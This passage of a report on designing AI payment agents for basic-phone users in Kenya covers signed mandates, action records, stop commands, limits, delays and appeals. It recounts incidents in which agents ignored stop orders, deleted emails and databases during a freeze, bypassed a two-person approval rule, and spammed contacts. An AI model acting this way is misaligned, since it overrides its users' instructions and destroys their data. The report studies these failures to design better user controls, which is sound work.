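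### What does a signed authorisation prove?

Payment companies are developing signed authorisations for AI agents, partly so that nobody has to rely on one company's logs in a dispute. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses digital signatures, which are codes made with a secret key. Other people can check a signature, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the document. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present works like this:

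1. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs a statement of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts two authorisations, called mandates. One lets it complete the purchase and the other lets it pay.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app or a browser, shows them to the user. This must run on fixed code, not a language model, so that the agent can't change what she sees.
4. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
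5. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and send back signed receipts.

A user can also sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted merchants. The agent then signs the final purchase with its own key, and the other companies involved check that the purchase stays within those limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to restate its understanding of the request before the user approves.

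In both versions, the agent drafts what the user signs, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what she wants. If the mother's agent chose the school in Siaya and the screen showed "St Mary's Primary, KES 12,500", her signature would prove that she approved that payment, which would help the company more than her. If she had signed a limit that allowed only the school in Kisumu, the other companies would have rejected the payment to Siaya, but that protection depends on the agent putting the right school in the limit. Signatures can show whether someone altered a payment or exceeded a limit, but not whether the agent understood her.

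She probably couldn't use AP2 from a basic phone. Its examples of trusted surfaces are apps, browsers and mobile platforms. A USSD menu could run on fixed code, but an ordinary basic phone has no key to sign with. AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign with its key instead. That signature would make later changes to the record detectable, but it would show only that the provider recorded her approval.

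A basic phone can sign if its SIM card holds a key. In Estonia, Mobile-ID users have such SIM cards and approve signatures with a PIN, without needing a smartphone. But the mother still couldn't read the signed file. AP2's sample advance authorisation for one pair of shoes is well over 1,000 characters of code. Sending it would take at least seven linked texts, and she would need software to decode it.

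She might not have a copy of the signed documents either. AP2 lists the agent, the merchant and the payment companies as possible sources of these documents in a dispute, but it does not specify how long they must keep them or how anyone can obtain them. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how a related shopping protocol uses AP2, says companies may need to check a mandate months later.

The card networks are working on similar schemes. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, says AP2 defines how companies communicate a user's permission and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. Verifiable Intent links the user to a key, often through her device, so it has the same drawback for basic phones. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps merchants recognise approved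 agents, but recognising an agent wouldn't show what the customer had asked for.

None of this is a finished industry standard. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance announced that Google and Mastercard had contributed their schemes for further development. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group that will write the payment specifications, and the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists the work as under way. AP2's first version supports cards, and support for electronic wallets and instant bank transfers such as India's UPI is planned for later.

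### "Send 4,500 to my brother"

Suppose a woman phones a voice agent and says, "Send 4,500 to my brother." She has two brothers, Peter and James, both in the agent's contacts. She means Peter, but the agent sends the money to James, who spends it. She says the agent never told her which brother it had chosen. The company says that it did and that she agreed. AP2 wouldn't fit this payment without changes, because there is no merchant to sign an order.

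| Who | What they can show without an action record | What an action record adds |
|---|---|---|
| The caller | The call's time and length, a receipt naming James, and receipts for earlier payments to Peter | Her words and the agent's question, if the company gives her a copy |
| The agent's company | An order to pay James 4,500 shillings | What she said, which contacts matched, what the agent asked and what she answered |
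| The mobile money provider | The amount, recipient and time, and how someone approved the payment | Nothing, unless the company shares the record |
| The phone company | That the call took place and how long it lasted | Nothing |
| James | That he received the money, and whether he was expecting it | Nothing |

Without a record, the burden of proof probably decides the case. If the caller has to prove that the agent didn't ask, she will struggle, because her evidence is indirect. Regular payments to Peter make her account plausible, and a very short call would help, because an agent can hardly greet a caller, hear the request and read it back in eight seconds. If the company has to prove that she agreed to pay James, the receipt won't be enough, because it shows only where the money went.

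An action record could help either side. She has a strong claim if the record shows that the agent found two brothers and picked one without asking, but the company has a strong defence if the record shows that the agent asked, "Send 4,500 to James?" and she answered yes.

The burden of proof also affects whether companies keep good records. A company with poor records will win more disputes if customers have to prove their claims, but it has a reason to keep good ones if it has to prove that the customer agreed. The main objection is that a caller could commit fraud by sending James the money, claiming she meant Peter and sharing the refund with James. That risk is real, but the company can protect itself by recording the confirmation, while an honest caller has no comparable protection. This is a good reason to put the burden on the company, at least for disputes about what its agent heard,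 asked and did.

### What should an action record contain?

For the payment to James, a useful action record would contain:

- the caller's words, as audio or as the text she sent
- what the agent understood, including the action, the amount and the recipient
- any other matches it found, and the rule or information it used to choose
- the exact confirmation request, and her reply
- the time of each step, and whether each message was delivered
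- how the agent checked who she was, and any standing permission it relied on
- the payment order, the provider's reference number and the result
- the version of the software, and any later complaint.

The company should save these details as the agent works. If it asks a language model afterwards why the agent chose James, the model may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. A saved list showing that two contacts matched is much better evidence.

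The caller also needs some assurance that the company hasn't edited the record. The company could text her a summary straight after the payment: "You said: send 4,500 to my brother. Sent KES 4,500 to James Ouma, 2:05pm. 2 brothers matched. Wrong? Reply NO. Record K7QM2XA94TDW6HRB". The summary is 134 characters, so it fits in one text, and it might alert her to the mistake before James spends the money.

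The code at the end would be a fingerprint of the full record, calculated by software. If the company later changed the record, the two would no longer match. A code of 16 characters, drawn from a set of 32 letters and digits, has about 10^24 possible values, far too many for a company to search through in a dispute over 4,500 shillings. The caller couldn't check the code herself, but an expert working for a regulator or a court could. If the company claimed to have no record, her text would be evidence that it once had one, and a tribunal might draw the same sort of inference as in Moffatt's case.

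### The privacy cost of keeping recordings

Call recordings are cheap to store. At ordinary phone quality, 64 kilobits a second, a 30-second call takes 240 kilobytes, so a million calls would fit on one hard drive. The greater risk is to privacy. A recording may include a PIN spoken aloud, a relative talking in the background or the reason for a payment, such as a hospital bill. Thieves could use a stolen recording to imitate the caller's voice. A husband who knows his wife's PIN might be able to listen to her calls.

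A company could keep only a transcript, which reveals less than a recording. But if the agent misheard "4,500" as "45,000", a transcript from the same speech recognition software would contain the same error. It would look like proof that the agent had done what the caller asked, and only the audio could show otherwise.

The company can limit the harm by keeping only the few seconds that contain the instruction, the confirmation request and the answer, and by using them only for disputes. Deleting them after five days, the Indian deadline for reporting some losses, would be too soon for the mother. Ninety days would have covered her, and the company could keep a disputed recording until the case ended. Under the GDPR, a customer can generally ask for a copy of her recording, and a company may refuse to erase one that it needs for a legal claim. A customer who can't store an audio file could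 listen to the recording by calling a number and proving who she is.

AP2 gives more weight to privacy. Its documentation lists users' prompts among the sensitive information the protocol is meant to protect, and the mandates reveal only selected details to each company. A merchant doesn't need to know why someone is buying something. But in a dispute over a misunderstood instruction, the user's own words are the most important evidence, and she would still have to get them from the company that runs the agent.

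## How can an agent be built so that users can stop it, undo its actions and appeal?

An action record helps the mother in Kisumu only after the money has gone. To limit the damage earlier, the company that provides her agent has to give her controls that work from a basic phone. It has to plan them before the first payment because it can't add some of them later.

### How agents fail the people who use them

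*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. Six of these kinds concern whether a user can notice, stop or repair what an agent does. An incident can count under more than one kind.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Where the agent mostly led the task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user couldn't see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 | An agent tidying a computer deleted about 15 years of family photos |
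| The user couldn't easily pause or limit it | 81 | 36 | A coding agent deleted a company's database during an explicit freeze |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 152 | 38 | More than 170 apps went live with a login check that worked backwards |
| The user saw the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 54 | An agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 | A telecoms bot kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
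| Nobody could undo or repair the harm | 42 | 20 | An agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and couldn't restore her place |

The counts don't show how often agents fail, because the databases depend on what journalists and others report. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed over 200 in all. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of failure types is more reliable than the counts. The list doesn't separate people on phones from people at computers.

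The school fees example belongs in the third row, because the payment text looked like good news, and perhaps also in the last row. Wang and colleagues argue that what a user can see, stop and undo depends mostly on how a company sets up its agent, and less on how capable the model is. A more capable model would choose the wrong St Mary's less often, but the mother would be no better off when it did.

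### Telling an agent to stop by text message

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before doing anything. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and a screenshot of what followed. At 6:00pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept deleting emails. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

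Wang and colleagues report that the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by then. However, the screenshot shows it planning to "trash" them, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so they may have been recoverable. Krebs on Security (2026) also covered the incident. All these accounts rely on Yue's own posts, but Yue, as a director of AI safety, had little reason to invent this story.

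The instruction to wait was only a sentence in the conversation. Yue's real inbox was much larger than her test inbox, so the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier parts with a shorter version, and lost the instruction. Her orders to stop then seem to have gone into the same conversation as more text for the model to consider. They should have gone to a program that could shut the model down.

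Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", in several languages and with any number of exclamation marks. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of Yue's phrases. The release expanded an existing list, so a plain "stop" may have worked even in February.

The stop phrase has to be the whole message. By default, anything else the user writes during a run only steers the agent, starting from the model's next turn. "Stop, that's the wrong school" would therefore probably steer the agent without stopping it. Neither the release notes nor the help page mentions Swahili, so "acha" ("stop") might not work either.

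An exact list makes sense for an agent that handles ordinary conversation, because otherwise it might shut down whenever a message mentions a bus stop. A payment agent should be less strict about what counts as an order to stop. A mistaken pause takes the user one text and a few minutes to fix, but she may lose the fees if the agent misses a real order. The agent could pause the payment whenever a message contains a stop word in any language its customers use, and then ask what she meant.

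The program that checks for stop words should sit between the phone network and the model. When it finds one, it should end the run, cancel queued payments and block the agent's access to the wallet, then text the user a list of what has already gone through. This is cheap to build, but it has to stop everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's users, for example, have to ask the agent separately to end some background processes. In some countries, messaging services also treat STOP as a request to unsubscribe from a number, which could block the text confirming that the agent has stopped.

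Yue could run to a computer, but when a company runs the agent on its own servers, the customer can't unplug the machine, and her phone may be her only control. Wang and colleagues describe a German man whose Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at 2am while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it played until the police entered his flat and unplugged it.

### Research on systems that people can contest

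Stop words are for actions, but for decisions about the user, such as a refused loan, designers need to know how people challenge an outcome. The law gives them little practical help. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) point out that laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act provide for explanations but don't translate them into system requirements.

In 2022, Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed the literature and used it to develop a framework of five features and six development practices. The poster *Contestable AI by Design* lists the features as built-in safeguards, controls for correcting or overriding the system, explanations, requests for human intervention, and tools for scrutiny. Third parties can use the last two on behalf of individuals or groups. Alfrink and colleagues called the framework preliminary. It collects what researchers had proposed, so it is useful as a checklist but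 is not evidence that the features work.

In a large online experiment in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested ways to appeal social media platforms' decisions to remove content. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made people see the decision as fairer or feel more in control. In 2021 work cited by Leofante and colleagues, they favoured involving users in the design of the system itself.

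Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. People rated the information they got as fairer when they were given an explanation, and the procedure as fairer when they could contest the decision. They found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes this to suggest that the mere presence of a human may not be enough.

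Both experiments measured how people felt about a decision, not whether they got a wrong one changed. A lender might get the same ratings even if nobody answered its appeals phone line. Adding a human reviewer did not improve perceived fairness, but the reviewer might still correct many errors.

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later study of people subject to such decisions, found that they wanted help in making sense of the decision, support while contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. Letting users reply WHY can begin to help them make sense of a decision. Support and clarity about responsibility mostly require people, and a company that says whose mistake it was.

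### Limits in the payment system

If the mother texts her agent "never spend more than 2,000 without asking", the instruction may fail, as Yue's did. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against other requests. A payment system can refuse a payment whatever the model decides. The mother could keep her agent's money in a separate wallet holding, say, 15,000 shillings, or have the provider refuse any agent payment above 2,000 shillings to an account she has never paid before.

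The separate wallet would cap her total loss, but the 12,500 shillings would still have gone to Siaya. The rule about new accounts would have blocked the payment and forced the agent to come back to her, but it also means she has to approve an exception for each new school, clinic or landlord. The rule also needs a limit on the daily total, because an agent could otherwise get round it, even unintentionally, by paying in instalments.

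Some limits should cover what the agent may do at all. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent set up only to report would have returned a list. A limit on messages can also help. After Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). The article doesn't describe any attempt to stop the agent, so the case differs from Yue's, but a cap of 20 messages an hour would have limited the number of messages, and also the bill on a service that charges for each text.

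None of these limits works if the agent has all of its owner's permissions. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An agent that pays with the mother's PIN can do anything she can, so it needs a separate permission that the provider can restrict and withdraw.

### A delay before the money moves

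A service can also queue a payment, text the user the details, and send the money an hour later unless she cancels. M-PESA's original name check worked like this, but gave users only 15 seconds to cancel.

The hour should start only when the network reports that the notice has reached her phone. Her CANCEL should go to the payment queue without passing through the model. The receipt can then record whether the CANCEL arrived before the money left, which the two sides would otherwise dispute.

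Like a confirmation request, the notice has to name the town. The service could also use the hour to ask the school whether it has a pupil called Achieng Otieno. The school in Siaya would presumably say no. Asking would give a child's name to a school that doesn't need it, but this loss of privacy is small compared with three weeks of missed lessons.

Some payments are too urgent to delay. Suppose the agent gets 2% of payments wrong and an hour's notice lets her catch 30% of those errors. For the 12,500-shilling school fees, the delay would save 75 shillings on average (0.02 × 0.3 × 12,500). A saving of that size is worth an hour's wait when the fees are due on Friday, but not when a clinic won't start treatment until the deposit arrives.

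The delay can therefore apply only to payments that are hard to reverse and go to a new recipient, so that money for her usual landlord goes at once. She could also text NOW to skip the delay, but a fraudster who has talked her into a payment will tell her to do that. A provider could make the delay compulsory for large payments to new accounts, except those of registered hospitals, but this would still hold up some genuine emergency payments. The provider has to choose between allowing more fraud and delaying more emergency payments.

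Traders face a different risk, because a customer could show a trader the notice of a queued payment, take the maize and then cancel the payment. The trader should hand over the goods only when his own phone shows that the money has arrived.

Organisations can also delay some decisions about the user. For example, a provider could text a customer the date it will block their account over missing documents and a way to object before then. If the provider suspects theft, it has no time to give such notice. When a loan is refused, there is no action to postpone, so the applicant depends on review.

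Delay matters most when an action can't be undone. Wang and colleagues argue that undo is possible only if the agent's action preserves what is needed to reverse it. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire section of a user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Before choosing a payment route, an agent should check whether it allows reversal, since business payments through M-PESA may not be reversible. When rescheduling a clinic visit, the agent should secure the new appointment before cancelling the old one. Otherwise it may lose both, because another patient can take the old slot within minutes.

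### Getting from a text message to a person

An agent's messages should include a reference number so that users can identify what they are complaining about. A six-digit number such as 204817 takes up 12 characters, including "Ref" and the punctuation, and has a million possible values. Digits suit narrow channels better than a mixture of letters and digits, because people can type each one with a single press, read them aloud without confusing M and N, and often recognise them even if they can't read words. The loan refusal drafted earlier has room for a reference number, even with the statement that a computer made the decision. The number should identify the case but never give access to it by itself, since anyone who glimpses the phone can copy it.

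A user should be able to object to an action by replying to the message that reports it, as Indian bank customers will be able to do from January 2027. A one-word reply is enough to open a complaint if the service attaches the record of the action. The company has to send these messages from a number that accepts replies, and should preferably pay for the replies. If the user leaves out the reference number, the service can assume she means the last payment and ask her to confirm.

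A person eventually has to review the case, and that reviewer needs the record of what the agent did. Without it, the mother has to explain the agent's actions over the phone, and she may not know what they were. The reviewer also needs the authority to pay her back, because an employee who can only read out the original decision just makes her wait longer.

If staff spent ten minutes on each of M-PESA's 4,000 daily reversal requests, the work would fill 83 eight-hour shifts a day. If a good record cut the time to six minutes, it would fill 50 shifts, and if software could also settle four in five cases, the rest would need only ten. These times are guesses, but they show why the record is worth paying for even for the company, which has to pay the reviewers.

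The danger is that the company lets its software decide the cases that cost the least to refuse. A customer should be able to reach a human reviewer by sending one more text, and the company should count how often reviewers overturn the software's decisions.

### A helper who can't spend the money

Many mobile money users already rely on someone else, often by handing over their phone and PIN. Sowon, Munyendo and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services*, designed a safer way to send somebody to collect cash in Kenya. It works on basic phones:

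1. The account holder starts a withdrawal, and an automated call checks her voice.
2. She assigns the withdrawal to the helper's phone number.
3. The helper goes to a cash agent, selects the withdrawal on his own phone and enters his own PIN.
4. The provider sends the same one-time code to the helper and the cash agent.
5. The cash agent compares the codes and hands over the money, and the account holder gets a notification.

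The helper can collect only that sum, and he never learns her PIN or holds her phone. In existing practice, one participant changed her PIN after each errand, and some cash agents phoned the account holder to ask whom she had sent.

In March 2024, 32 users in Nairobi, 13 with basic phones, tried the process on paper mock-ups while a researcher acted as the phone. The team also demonstrated it to 15 cash agents. Both groups generally preferred it to what they already used. Some users confused the two roles, though the test required each of them to play both. Others worried that a code might expire during a network delay or in a long queue. The helper needs a registered phone, which rules out many teenagers, and the prompts exclude people who can't read.

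About half of the users still said they would send only someone they trusted, because a helper who has collected the cash can keep it. Sowon and colleagues studied what people thought of the process, with no real money involved, so their results can't show whether it would reduce theft.

Someone helping a user deal with an AI agent could have even less power. The mother might let her sister read the record of one payment, stop anything still in the queue and argue the appeal, but not send money or change a recipient. A one-time code could give her sister access to complaint 204817 for two weeks, so that she could deal with the company on the mother's behalf, as the law students did in Kampala.

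Such a helper can still do harm. A controlling husband could see where his wife's money goes and stop her payments, including those she is making to leave him. The service can make each permission expire, text the owner about everything the helper does, and let her remove him with one word. These measures protect her from a nosy cousin but do little if her husband holds the phone, since he will read the texts first. She then needs a shop or call centre that can freeze the helper's access without sending a message about it.

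### The school fees, text by text

The exchange below is an illustration, and no real service is known to work this way. The agent has paid the school in Siaya and queued a lunch payment of 1,500 shillings there. The receipt names the town, and this time the mother reads it immediately.

| What she texts | What the service texts back | Characters in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet. The receipt arrives at 2:05pm. | Paid KES 12,500 to St Mary's Primary, Siaya, a/c 731904, for Achieng Otieno, term 1. Fee KES 30. Ref 204817. Reply WHY, STOP or WRONG. Help 0800 000 000. | 153 |
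| WHY | You wrote: St Mary's. 3 schools matched: Kisumu, Siaya, Nakuru. Agent chose Siaya (largest) without asking you. Wrong school? Reply WRONG. | 138 |
| STOP | Stopped. Your agent can send no more money until you text START. Cancelled: KES 1,500 lunch fee, due 6pm. Ref 204817 is already paid. To dispute: WRONG. | 152 |
| WRONG 204817. Achieng is at St Mary's Kisumu, not Siaya. | Complaint 204817 opened 2:31pm. We asked the Siaya school to return KES 12,500. Answer by 5pm Tue. Reply CALL to talk to a person (free). | 137 |
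| Nothing. The answer arrives on Tuesday. | 204817: not refunded. Siaya school did not answer and your text named no town. To appeal to a person who can change this, reply APPEAL by 30 Jan. | 145 |
| APPEAL 204817. Agent found 3 schools and should have asked me which. | Appeal 204817 received. Grace Mwangi will phone you Wed 10am. Have the school's fee letter ready. A helper may join. To change the time, reply TIME. | 148 |

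The mother's longest message has 68 characters, so each of her messages would fit in an 80-character USSD reply. The company's reason for refusing is true, since her text named no town. She can answer it well in her last message only because the answer to WHY told her that the agent had found three schools.

Texting STOP saves the lunch money but can't recover the fees, and the reply has to say so. A user who reads only "Stopped" might think the whole problem was over and never file a complaint.

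An appeal needs a phone call because text messages are too limited. Grace Mwangi has to hear about the fees letter, look at the full record and perhaps ring the school in Siaya, and the mother may want to ask why the company thinks the missing town was her fault. If the company wants to see the letter itself, the mother also needs help from a shop or someone with a smartphone. A user who can't read needs to be able to phone from the first message, so the receipt has to include the helpline number, and she has to know it before a problem arises.

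The call carries its own risk because fraudsters also phone people. Mwangi should quote the reference number and never ask for a PIN. A mother who is unsure can hang up and ring the number on the receipt.

If she had learned of the mistake three weeks later, as in the original story, the same texts would still work as long as her phone had kept the receipt. But by then the school in Siaya would also have received the lunch money, and it might have spent both payments.

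### Does easy reversal invite fraud?

Customers can abuse a process for reversing payments. One cash agent told Sowon and colleagues that a customer can withdraw cash and then tell Safaricom she used the wrong cash agent. Safaricom asks him whether he checked her ID. If he didn't, he said, it automatically sends the money back to her, and he loses the cash. This is one man's account, but it explains why some cash agents disliked a process that hid customers' names from them. Hiding the names would have protected customers' privacy, but it would also have left cash agents without evidence to dispute a false claim.

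A service can make it easy to cancel a queued payment because the recipient has not yet received the money. Reversing a completed payment takes money out of the recipient's wallet, so it should require evidence or the recipient's agreement.

When the record shows that an agent guessed, the company can refund the customer from its own funds and pursue the recipient itself. The trader who sold the maize keeps his money, and the company carries the risk of false claims. It can choose which claims to review. Suppose one claim in five is false, a review catches three-quarters of the false ones, and each review costs 300 shillings. Reviews then save more than they cost, on average, for claims above 2,000 shillings (300 ÷ (0.2 × 0.75)). Below that, it is cheaper to pay without a review, with a yearly limit on unreviewed refunds per customer because people would otherwise learn to make false claims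 just under the threshold.
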